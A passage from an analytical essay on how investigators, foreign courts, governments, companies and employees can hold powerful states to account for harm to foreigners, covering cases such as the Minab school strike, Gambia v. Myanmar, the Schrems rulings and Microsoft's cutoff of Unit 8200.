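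This does not show that software chose the school. Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, considers it possible but said a human analyst could have made the same mistake. Military Times reports that former military officials blamed people who had fed outdated data into Maven. CNN reported in July that military systems had warned users that the information was out of date. In September, officials told Bloomberg about several failures, including gaps in what the military knew about the site, fewer staff to protect civilians and too much reliance on AI.

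These accounts are compatible. Old data can enter a fast system, and people in a hurry can skip the check that would have caught it. To find out how much each failure mattered, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the building, whether it recommended a strike, who approved it and how long that person took. The Pentagon holds those records. There is good evidence that AI helped with targeting in the campaign, but its part in this strike is so far unproven.

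### Facts, admissions and remedies

An investigation can fully establish what was done and still change nothing for the victims. Minab is close to such a case, because investigators established within two weeks that the missile was very probably American, but the US government has not officially admitted it. Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Leaked findings do not count as an admission, because the government can go on denying them.

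The US military responded differently in other cases. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month. In Yemen, the military acknowledged the deaths at the port but paid the families nothing. At Lamerd, another Iranian town, Central Command blamed an Iranian cruise missile despite clear video and physical evidence of a new American missile, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026).

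Delay can help a government nearly as much as denial. In July more than two dozen senators asked for the Minab findings within a week, and the Pentagon answered that it had no updates. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that in October the Pentagon was planning to hold back its report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A report released afterwards could not affect the vote. The Pentagon was still investigating on 9 November, when a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, cited the school in an article of impeachment against Hegseth.

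Amnesty International USA has called for truth, justice and reparations for the families. In March, China pledged $200,000 through the Red Cross, the closest thing to compensation so far. The money may have helped, but none of it came from the United States.

The earlier condition for deterrence, q × s > g, can show why good investigations may achieve so little. The chance of a sanction, q, is really two chances multiplied together:

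q = d × p

Here d is the chance that investigators establish what happened, and p is the chance that someone then punishes the state. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that d = 0.5, p = 0.04 and the state loses 400 if punished. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.04 × 400 = 8. Perfect investigators would raise d to 1 and the expected loss to 16, which is still far below a gain of 100.

This is a little too pessimistic, because d and p are not independent. A list of dead children with names and ages probably makes a sanction more likely than a disputed total does. Senators also can't demand answers about a strike until they have heard of it.

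### When the investigator is wrong

A surrogate can also bring about a sanction with inaccurate information. The best-known case involves a company, Shell, which planned in 1995 to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, took samples, and estimated in June that it held about 5,500 tonnes of oil, roughly 100 times Shell's own figure.

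Motorists in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and on 20 June the company gave up its plan. In September Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace UK, wrote to Shell to apologise for the estimate. The activists had taken samples from a pipe leading to the storage tanks and treated them as samples of the tanks' contents. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that Shell had hired to audit the buoy, published its findings the following month and confirmed that the estimate was far too high.

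Greenpeace therefore corrected itself before the auditor did, which is to its credit, but the boycott had already worked, and a sanction of that kind is hard to reverse. Greenpeace's defenders can reasonably reply that the campaign began weeks before the estimate and that its main objection was to any dumping of industrial waste at sea. It is hard to know how many motorists would have boycotted Shell if the estimate had been 50 tonnes.

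The mistake arose because Shell had both the best information about the buoy and the strongest reason to understate its contents, so campaigners had grounds to distrust a figure that turned out to be nearly right. An independent audit before the boycott would have helped both sides. Such audits are rarely possible in military investigations, since no air force will let an outside company inspect its targeting records.

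### What AI does to evidence

AI has made choosing targets faster, but investigators have not kept pace. By O'Connor's account, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, while Airwars needed months to identify the dead from one of those strikes. Most of the others may have killed no civilians, but finding out requires investigating each one, and with a backlog of thousands, nobody will ever examine many of them.

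Investigators also have to check whether footage is AI-generated. During an Israeli attack on Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, a video of an explosion at the prison gate spread online, and several news organisations ran it. That October, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the video was AI-generated and had come from a covert network of accounts. The attack was real and killed many people. A fake video of a real attack is especially damaging because anyone who wants to deny the attack can point to it.

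AI can also discredit genuine pictures by accident. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of diggers preparing rows of small graves. When people asked chatbots about it, the chatbots attributed it to other disasters. Fact-checkers later confirmed it was real, but a correction usually reaches fewer people than the original doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit wrongdoers get from such doubt the "liar's dividend".

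However, much of the false evidence about Minab was low-tech and did not need AI. Some accounts claimed that a failed Iranian missile had hit the school, and as proof they used falsely captioned photographs from Zanjan, a city in north-west Iran.

The same technology helps investigators. In 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 AI models on 25 of its staff's travel photographs and found that the best models beat Google Lens, a standard image-search tool, at identifying where they were taken. Some models also gave wrong answers with great confidence. Today's models are probably much better, and a model could sort 1,300 military assessments far faster than a reporter can. Even so, an investigator should treat a model's answer as a lead and match the landmarks herself.

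Fakes make evidence from several sources more valuable. Someone who faked a video of a strike would also need craters on satellite images from companies they do not control, debris of the right type, and families who recognise the names of the dead. The Minab findings have held up largely because they did not depend on any one clip. But this kind of checking is slow, and it works worst where there are few cameras and no safe way to reach witnesses.

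Some cameras now offer a partial remedy by attaching a cryptographic signature to a picture when it is taken, so that others can detect later changes. Google built this into its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. A signature cannot show that a caption is true, however, and social media platforms often remove it. In Minab, where the authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media, a parent might also prefer a picture that nobody can trace.

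## Courts outside the powerful state

Unlike an investigator, a court can order compensation, send an officer to prison or ban a company from doing business. Foreign and international courts look especially promising to outsiders because the powerful state does not run them.

To get anything from such a court, a case has to pass five gates:

- *Standing.* Someone must be entitled to bring the case. In criminal cases this is usually a prosecutor, who can decline. At the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, only a state can sue.
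- *Jurisdiction.* The court must have power over this defendant and this kind of dispute. International courts get most of their power from the consent of states.
- *Immunity.* One country's courts generally cannot hear claims over what another country's armed forces did. The ICJ upheld this rule in 2012, when it found that Italian courts had wronged Germany by allowing claims for Nazi war crimes. Presidents and foreign ministers are also immune from prosecution abroad while they hold office.
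- *Evidence.* The judges must accept that the conduct happened and that it broke the law.
- *Enforcement.* Someone must carry out the judgment, often against a party that rejects it.

The families of the workers killed at Ras Isa would fail early in several courts. A German judge would have to dismiss a claim against the United States because the country has immunity. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, but neither Yemen nor the United States has joined it, and Washington has sanctioned many of its judges.

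In the earlier condition for deterrence, q × s > g, a court's q is the chance of passing all five gates, so a single bad gate does a lot of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a case has a 0.9 chance at each of the first four and a 0.05 chance at enforcement. Then

q = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033

With the same sanction of 400 and gain of 100 as before, the state's expected loss is about 13. Even if better lawyers and evidence made passing the first four gates certain, the expected loss would rise only to 20. If the chance of enforcement rose to 0.5, the expected loss would be about 131, which is more than the gain, so the state would comply. The calculation leaves out the harm an unenforced judgment sometimes does to a state's reputation.

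### Universal jurisdiction

A country's criminal courts normally try crimes linked to the country, such as those with a local victim. *Universal jurisdiction* lets them try a few very grave crimes, such as genocide and torture, that foreigners committed abroad against other foreigners.

Prosecution in a foreign court works well when the law allows it, witnesses can testify and the suspect can be arrested. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian colonel, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. German law required no link between the crime and Germany. Survivors who had fled to Germany could testify, and the police could arrest Raslan because he had moved there too.

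Such trials were rare for a long time. *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer, 2011) counted 1,051 complaints, including cases that authorities took up on their own initiative, but only 32 defendants who had been tried, or about 3%. Roughly three quarters of the 32 were Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia.

Langer explains this by what a government gains and loses when it allows a trial. A prosecution can win it the support of human rights groups and of voters who care about abuses abroad. But the defendant's own state may retaliate, and a stronger state can do more harm. Governments therefore concentrate on defendants whom nearly everyone condemns and whose own states will not defend them. In the earlier condition for when a surrogate acts, w × h + b > c + r, the retaliation the surrogate expects, r, decides most cases.

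American lawyers tested this in Germany in 2004 and 2006, when they asked the federal prosecutor to investigate Donald Rumsfeld, who had run the US Defense Department, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. There was plenty of evidence of the abuse, including photographs. The prosecutor declined both times, the second time mainly because the suspects were not in Germany and an investigation there had little prospect of success. This legal reason may have been the real one, so although Langer's theory predicts the refusals, they do not prove it.

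Langer finds the pattern partly reassuring because it makes judicial chaos and unmanageable quarrels between states unlikely. But it also means that prosecutors will probably never open the cases of people whom a powerful state has harmed.

The practice has grown since then. *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason 2019) surveyed complaints from 1961 to 2017 and found that the number and frequency of trials had risen significantly. Many experts believed that universal jurisdiction was in decline because they focused too much on Belgium, which repealed its broad law in 2003, and on Spain. Langer and Eason write that growth elsewhere went unnoticed because most defendants were low-level and governments did not publicise the trials.

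*Universal Jurisdiction Is Not Disappearing* (Langer, 2015) also describes a shift in purpose, from "global enforcer", where a state pursues grave crimes anywhere, to "no safe haven", where a state refuses to shelter the people who committed them. A government that does not want torturers living among the refugees they tortured has its own reason to prosecute them, but much less reason to pursue a general who stays in their own country.

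The growth was uneven across defendants' home countries. According to *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026), African defendants accounted for 52.9% of cases between 2008 and 2017. Syrian officials have since become frequent targets, while the absence of Western defendants contributes to accusations of selective enforcement.

In 2025, the latest year with annual figures, prosecutors and judges in 20 countries handled 91 cases according to REDRESS's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), or 86 according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). The two organisations worked on the same review and agree on 34 new cases and 23 convictions. Both numbers are slightly lower than the 36 new cases and 27 convictions that ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) gives for 2024, although the two organisations describe the figures as rising year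 by year. The totals also include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or the victim, which makes them hard to compare with Langer's.

A Finnish court recently convicted a Russian paramilitary commander, who had travelled to Finland, of war crimes committed in Ukraine in 2014. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, calls the conviction a milestone. Finland already had poor relations with Russia, so the case put little goodwill at risk. The case shows that courts can use universal jurisdiction to convict a powerful state's nationals, at least if they travel and hold no high office.

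Most complaints fail on standing because a prosecutor decides whether to open a case. Some that get further fail on immunity. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he was still Syria's president when judges issued it, but left them free to issue another now that he was out of office. Once the police have a suspect in custody, however, enforcement is easy, which is unusual among courts that deal with foreign abuses.

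### The Yemeni complaint about Ramstein

In 2012 a US drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed relatives of the men who later challenged it in court. A US court treated the legality of the strike as a political question and did not examine it. Immunity would have blocked a suit against the United States in another country's courts, so the men sued Germany.

The complainants could bring their case in Germany because of Ramstein, an American air base in the south-west of the country. US drone pilots often sit in the United States, too far round the curve of the earth for a direct link to an aircraft over Yemen. Their signals go to a relay station at Ramstein, which passes them on by satellite. The complainants argued that Germany's constitution, which protects the right to life, obliged the German government to do something about the base's role.

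A court in Cologne dismissed the claim. According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), the higher court in Münster partly reversed that decision in March 2019 and ordered the German government to ensure that the United States complied with international law when using the base for strikes in Yemen. The complainants feared for their own safety, as ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* notes, and the order would have protected them from future strikes without compensating anyone for the 2012 strike. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in 2020.

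The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 15 July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreign civilians in a foreign war zone, even from the actions of another state. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* sets out the two conditions:

1. There must be a sufficient link to the German state.
2. There must be a serious risk of systematic violations of the international law that protects life, which includes both the law of war and human rights law.

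The claim failed because the court found no serious risk of systematic violations. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the relay station was a sufficient link. It allowed the government to accept the American view of who is a legitimate target as long as that view was tenable.

The complaint therefore cleared standing, jurisdiction and immunity but failed on evidence. Getting that far is remarkable for Yemeni villagers challenging an American drone programme. The second condition is very demanding. A family can perhaps show that one strike was unlawful, but to show that violations are systematic it needs to know how the United States chose its targets across many strikes, and the US military holds those records. The condition is even harder to meet because the government has room to defer to an ally's legal views.

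Commentators disagree about the ruling. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), written by the human rights lawyers who supported the complainants, treats it as a failure to stand up for international law. The headline of DW's *US drone war* (2025) stresses that Berlin is "not absolved of all responsibility". Völkerrechtsblog finds the court's risk assessment questionable but considers its recognition of the duty crucial. It argues that the conditions for that duty also seemed to be met when Germany approved arms exports to Israel during the assault on Gaza.

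The families in Khashamer lost, but later complainants now have a test they can try to meet with better evidence. The families from Ras Isa, for instance, would first have to connect the attack on the port with something in Germany.

### The Gambia's case for the Rohingya

In August 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The Rohingya lived inside Myanmar, but they count as affected outsiders here because Myanmar denied most of them citizenship. They could not bring a case to the ICJ themselves because they are not a state.

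Bangladesh was the obvious candidate to sue Myanmar on behalf of the Rohingya, but when it joined the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that bans genocide, it had restricted the clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. The Gambia, a small West African country unaffected by the violence, had made no such restriction, and neither had Myanmar. The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had prosecuted cases from the Rwandan genocide and had visited the Rohingya refugee camps. The Gambia sued in November 2019.

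The Gambia had help from other states with its genocide case against Myanmar. Good Morning America's *Top UN court rules that Myanmar must prevent genocide of Rohingya minority* reports that The Gambia filed on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of states with large Muslim populations. Eleven other states, including Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, later intervened, according to the International Court of Justice's *Public hearings on the merits of the case to be held* (2025).

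Myanmar argued that this support made the Organisation the real applicant, and that the Organisation could not sue because it is not a state. It also argued that The Gambia had suffered no injury of its own. The court rejected both arguments in its July 2022 judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. It found that The Gambia had sued in its own name, and that accepting political and financial support did not change that. It also held that any party to the convention can sue another over an alleged breach, whether or not it has been harmed, because all the parties share an interest in preventing genocide and owe their duties to one another. Such duties are called obligations *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties".

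The International Court of Justice voted fifteen to one to admit The Gambia's case against Myanmar. Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* describes the case as the first that an uninjured state had brought under the Genocide Convention. The Gambia is about as clear an example of a surrogate as international law offers, since the rule that allows it to sue does not require it to have any stake in the outcome.

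Evidence was a harder problem. Proving genocide requires showing that the killers intended to destroy the group, wholly or in part, so mass killing alone is not proof, and few governments write that intention down. On 19 November 2026 the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found that a state had done so. The judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). The majority inferred the intent from circumstantial evidence (Keitner, *Parsing the ICJ’s Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026).

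The six dissenting judges accepted that the army had committed serious abuses. But according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they thought it might have meant to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively, so genocide was not the only reasonable explanation. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the majority's approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring them will not necessarily protect anyone better. The distinction matters for surrogates because the court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention. If the judges had called the same killings crimes against humanity instead of genocide, they could not have ordered anything.

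The court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, to investigate and punish those responsible, and to compensate the victims. The amount will be settled at a later stage. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has given back and what compensation it proposes.

As of December 2026, enforcement of the judgment has stalled. President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, has said that Myanmar will not comply with measures it considers "inappropriate". According to the Associated Press' *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026), the court can only report this to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia, which are close to his government, can veto any action. He did complain that the word "genocide" had seriously damaged the country's reputation, so the judgment has already done Myanmar some harm. About 1.2 million Rohingya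 are still in Bangladesh.

Myanmar is also a weak state by world standards. The Gambia could not have brought this case against the United States, which accepted the Genocide Convention on condition that no state could take it to the ICJ without its specific consent. Yugoslavia tried to sue the United States during NATO's 1999 bombing, and the court struck the case from its list within weeks. China does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction under the convention either. Russia has no such protection, and Ukraine has a case pending against it.

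The court's willingness to rule against better-connected states is also uncertain. South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza is still years from a judgment. In *After Myanmar*, Mann (2026) argues that the Rohingya judgment considerably strengthens the legal case against Israel but may make the judges more cautious in deciding it.

### Schrems and the data of Europeans

The Court of Justice of the European Union is the most effective foreign court in this field, although it has never heard a claim against the United States. Its leverage came from a rule about business.

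EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data will be protected there to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. To spare each company from proving this, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare that a country or a scheme meets the test. The court can annul the declaration.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator about Facebook, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. He argued that Facebook could not lawfully send his data to a country where the intelligence services could search it and he had no remedy. An Irish court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

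In October 2015 the court annulled Safe Harbour, the scheme that Facebook and thousands of other companies relied on. The United States and the Commission negotiated a successor, Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson in the State Department to whom Europeans could complain. The court annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

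This put American companies in difficulty. Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers within months.

By then the US government had already changed its rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a two-stage complaints procedure. An official in the intelligence services reviews a complaint first. The complainant can then appeal to the new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission approved the new arrangement in July 2023, before Meta had to stop its transfers.

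The court's influence is unusually easy to trace here. The court objected that the ombudsperson lacked independence and binding powers, and the next American body had both, at least on paper.

The remedy is still weak. A complainant does not have to prove that anyone spied on her, which helps, because she could hardly know. But she never finds out, because she receives only a standard reply that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy. A president could also abolish the procedure with another order.

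The procedure also excludes most of the world, because a complaint must concern data that reached the United States from a place the US attorney general has designated. These places are the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. To qualify, a place must protect Americans' data in return and allow commercial data to flow to the United States, and designating it must serve American interests. A villager in Yemen whose phone the agency taps cannot use the procedure. The order's limits on surveillance apply to people of every nationality, so the villager gained a standard for judging the agency's conduct, but no information about that conduct and no way to have it sanctioned.

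Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the arrangement in the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. He argued that the American review body was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, holding that the review body was independent enough and that judicial review after collection was sufficient.

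The General Court judged the arrangement as it stood in July 2023, as EU law requires in such cases. It therefore did not consider that President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that is supposed to check whether the procedure works, in January 2025. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which decided both Schrems cases and does not have to follow the lower court.

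### Is the EU court a surrogate?

EU residents are outsiders affected by American surveillance. The court judged American conduct and imposed a consequence that no single Facebook user could have, so it seems to have acted as a surrogate.

But Europeans had much more control over this process than outsiders usually have. Their elected parliaments and governments wrote the data rules. Schrems brought the complaint himself and chose his own arguments. The judges do not answer directly to voters, but elected governments appoint them. The court falls somewhere between the elected union leader and the foreign campaigner on the earlier test of whether affected people can sanction whoever acts for them.

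How far the court acts as a surrogate also depends on who is complaining. EU data law protects everyone in the EU, whatever their nationality. The court is a surrogate in the full sense when it protects a Yemeni refugee in Berlin, who had no vote on any of the rules. Protecting an Austrian citizen is closer to a political community defending its own members, as governments have long done for citizens wronged abroad.

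The German judges in the Ramstein case had less of this connection with the people before them, and the ICJ had none. The court that issued the Schrems rulings therefore got the most from the United States while being the least like a surrogate. Its rulings are good evidence that a foreign court can influence a very powerful state, but weak evidence that one will do so for people without a strong government behind them.

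### What a court can withhold

The binding force and gravity of a judgment do not explain these results well. The ICJ's finding against Myanmar is binding and much graver than anything in the Schrems rulings, yet the American government changed its procedures and Myanmar's government has refused to.

| Case | Gate where it stopped | What the court controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jurisdiction | Usually standing, because prosecutors decline | The suspect, once the police have arrested him |
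| Ramstein | Evidence | The German government's conduct, and through it some influence over the base |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | Enforcement | Nothing that Myanmar needs, apart from its reputation |
| Schrems | None, though the remedy is narrow | American companies' use of European data |

A judgment has practical effect when the court controls something that the state or its firms want. The EU court could not order the National Security Agency to do anything, but it could make it unlawful for companies to send data to America, which both the companies and their government wanted to continue. The court in Koblenz had Raslan in custody.

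Control is not enough, because judges may decline to use it. The US military relies on Ramstein, so a German order about the base might have had real influence, but the Constitutional Court was reluctant to second-guess its own government about an ally. Using control also does harm at home. European companies depend on American cloud services, and after each Schrems ruling the Commission hurried to negotiate a new arrangement instead of letting data transfers stop. If the US government expects this, it may offer the smallest concession that the Commission will accept.

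If a court controls nothing the state wants, its judgment can supply the standard and the facts, but others have to impose the sanction. Governments could cite the finding against Myanmar when they refuse to sell it weapons, and banks could do the same when they refuse it loans.

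## Governments, companies and staff that withhold what a state needs

Anyone who supplies a state with something it wants can threaten to stop, without waiting for a court. Sanction by refusal usually goes like this:

1. The surrogate supplies something, such as money, intelligence, software or labour.
2. It attaches a condition to the supply.
3. It detects that the state has broken the condition.
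4. It stops the supply.

The state can then comply, substitute another supplier, or compel the first one to resume.

In 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, and the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal. Britain was running short of dollars and needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which it could not get without American support. The United States withheld that support until Britain agreed to leave. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the Fund approved about $1.3 billion. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, but this did not stop the invasion, which the United States launched from Kuwait instead.

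Britain had no other lender of that size, its reserves might not have lasted while it looked for one, and it could not make the Americans pay. The United States, by contrast, had another border to cross. A refusal costs a state most when there are few substitutes, when replacement is slow, and when the state has little power to force the supplier. As a rough formula for s, the state's loss in the earlier condition for deterrence:

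s = the smaller of (v × t + k) and m

Here v is what the supply is worth to the state each month, t is how many months it takes to replace, k is the lasting drawback of using the replacement, and m is what the state would lose by forcing the original supplier to carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = 20, t = 6, k = 30 and m = 200. The state would lose 20 × 6 + 30 = 150 by switching suppliers, which is less than the 200 it would lose by using force, so s = 150. A state that gains 100 from an abuse and is sure the supplier will cut it off should therefore comply. If a rival can take over in one month, s falls to 50 and the state switches suppliers. If the state would lose only 40 by forcing the supplier, it uses force instead.

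A state can respond to a refusal by replacing the supplier or by coercing it, and it will choose the option with the smaller loss. A surrogate therefore needs to be hard to replace and hard to coerce. Even a monopolist has little leverage over a government that can seize its factory. A company can also weaken its own refusal by continuing to deliver until its replacement is ready, because the state then avoids months without supply. In the first example, this reduces the state's loss from 150 to 30.

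### What the law lets uninjured states do

A government may have promised by treaty to provide what it now wants to withhold. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on what follows when a state breaks international law. Courts and governments often rely on these articles, although they are not a treaty.

Normally the state injured by a breach responds to it. Article 48 lets other states respond too if the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group of states in order to protect a common interest, which was the basis of The Gambia's case against Myanmar. They can also respond if it owed the duty to all states, as with the bans on aggression, slavery and genocide. An uninjured state can then demand that the wrongdoer stop and make reparation to the injured state or to the "beneficiaries of the obligation breached", who can be ordinary people. Article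 48 comes close to describing a surrogate in law, because the uninjured state acts for others and cannot claim anything for itself.

International lawyers divide the measures a state can take against another into *retorsion*, which is unfriendly but lawful, and *countermeasures*, which would be unlawful if they did not respond to the other state's breach. If a government shares intelligence voluntarily, stopping is retorsion. If an aviation treaty obliges it to admit another country's airline, banning that airline's flights has to be justified as a countermeasure. Countermeasures must be proportionate and aim to make the wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. They cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

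Article 54 deliberately leaves open whether uninjured states can take countermeasures. It preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without settling which measures are lawful. The Commission thought there was too little practice to decide the question, and most of it came from Western states. In 1986, for example, the United States suspended the landing rights of South Africa's national airline over apartheid, although a treaty guaranteed them. There has been more practice since. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and some lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure by uninjured states.

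The articles leave other gaps. Each state judges for itself whether a breach has occurred and bears the risk of being wrong. If several states take measures in response, the combined effect may be disproportionate even if each measure is proportionate. Article 48 also does not require a government to ask the victims what they want, so a state can invoke it lawfully while serving their interests poorly.

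These doubts matter less for refusals than for asset freezes, because much of what friendly states give each other is voluntary. International law can even be a reason to refuse, since under Article 16 a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility. A government may therefore stop supplying something mainly to protect itself.

### British and Colombian intelligence on drug boats

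That appears to be what Britain did in 2025. That September, the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, killing the people on board. The Trump administration argued that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make their members lawful targets. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law.

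On 11 November CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that more than a month earlier Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats. Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, and for years it had helped the US Coast Guard find boats to stop and search. According to CNN, British officials thought the US strikes on the boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. Canada had also told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats.

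The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed it and said nothing had impeded US actions. The report of a suspension is therefore credible but officially unconfirmed, and the public cannot tell whether or when the suspension ended.

On the day of CNN's report, Gustavo Petro, then Colombia's president, publicly ordered the security forces to suspend communications with American security agencies for as long as the attacks continued. Within days his ministers said that cooperation would go on, but Petro kept a narrower condition, that Colombian information not be used to help violate human rights. He had good reason to expect retaliation, since the US Treasury had sanctioned him in October and Colombia's forces relied on American help against armed groups.

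Neither refusal visibly changed the strikes, which had killed about 75 people by the time of CNN's report and more than 100 by the end of the year, and which continued in 2026. In October the strikes spread to the eastern Pacific. There is little reason to think Britain's refusal caused this, even though its intelligence from the Caribbean would be less useful there, because much of the cocaine bound for the United States travels by that route.

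The formula suggests why. The United States has its own satellites, drones and patrol aircraft, so v was probably small and t close to zero. The refusal also did not damage the US's reputation, because Britain would not admit to it. If Britain only wanted to avoid complicity, it may have succeeded, but that did not help the people in the boats. The refusal might even have made their position slightly worse, if the Americans went on firing with less information about who was on board.

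Another difference between the two governments is that Colombia was partly defending its own citizens, since Petro said that one strike had killed a Colombian fisherman. For the Venezuelans and Trinidadians killed in the strikes, Colombia was a surrogate, as Britain was.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that sells to an army faces the same choice, and it may know even less about how the army uses what it buys. Microsoft said in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

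In August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The archive held millions of calls, and much of it was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped it prepare air strikes.

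Some of Microsoft's staff had been campaigning against its Israeli military contracts for more than a year, under the name No Azure for Apartheid. They interrupted company events, camped at its headquarters near Seattle, and in late August occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review.

On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report and had disabled a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He based the decision on terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the reviewers had examined the company's own business records, not the recordings. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft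 could not have obtained itself.

The cutoff was narrow, as Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. It also came late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before the cutoff. Citing intelligence sources, it also reported that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military publicly confirmed this. An Israeli official told reporters that the unit had lost no operational capability.

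Several large companies sell cloud storage, so the interruption was short. Israel had also prepared for refusals. In October 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon barred both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel broke their terms of service. If the archive did go to Amazon, Amazon had already agreed not to cut off access as Microsoft did.

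Microsoft's decision had some value. The company confirmed part of a story that Palestinians could not have proved, and it set a precedent that its other military customers will have noticed. But a person whose calls were in the archive would presumably have wanted the calls deleted and the recording stopped, and moving the files to another company does neither.

### Staff who refuse the work

The protesters at Microsoft mostly put pressure on their employer without stopping work. Google's staff went a little further in 2018 over the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

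Staff can have leverage over their employer because their skills are scarce and it needs them for far more than one contract. A dozen resignations did Google little harm, but it had to worry that a thousand more might follow. Staff don't have the same leverage over the state, which can find another company. Palantir took over much of the work from Google, and it grew into the Maven software that American forces used in Iran.

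Employers can also outlast staff protests. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its Israeli cloud contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The 2018 refusal to work on Maven may have delayed the project and certainly embarrassed the Pentagon, but it is hard to argue that it protected anyone in Iran eight years later.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

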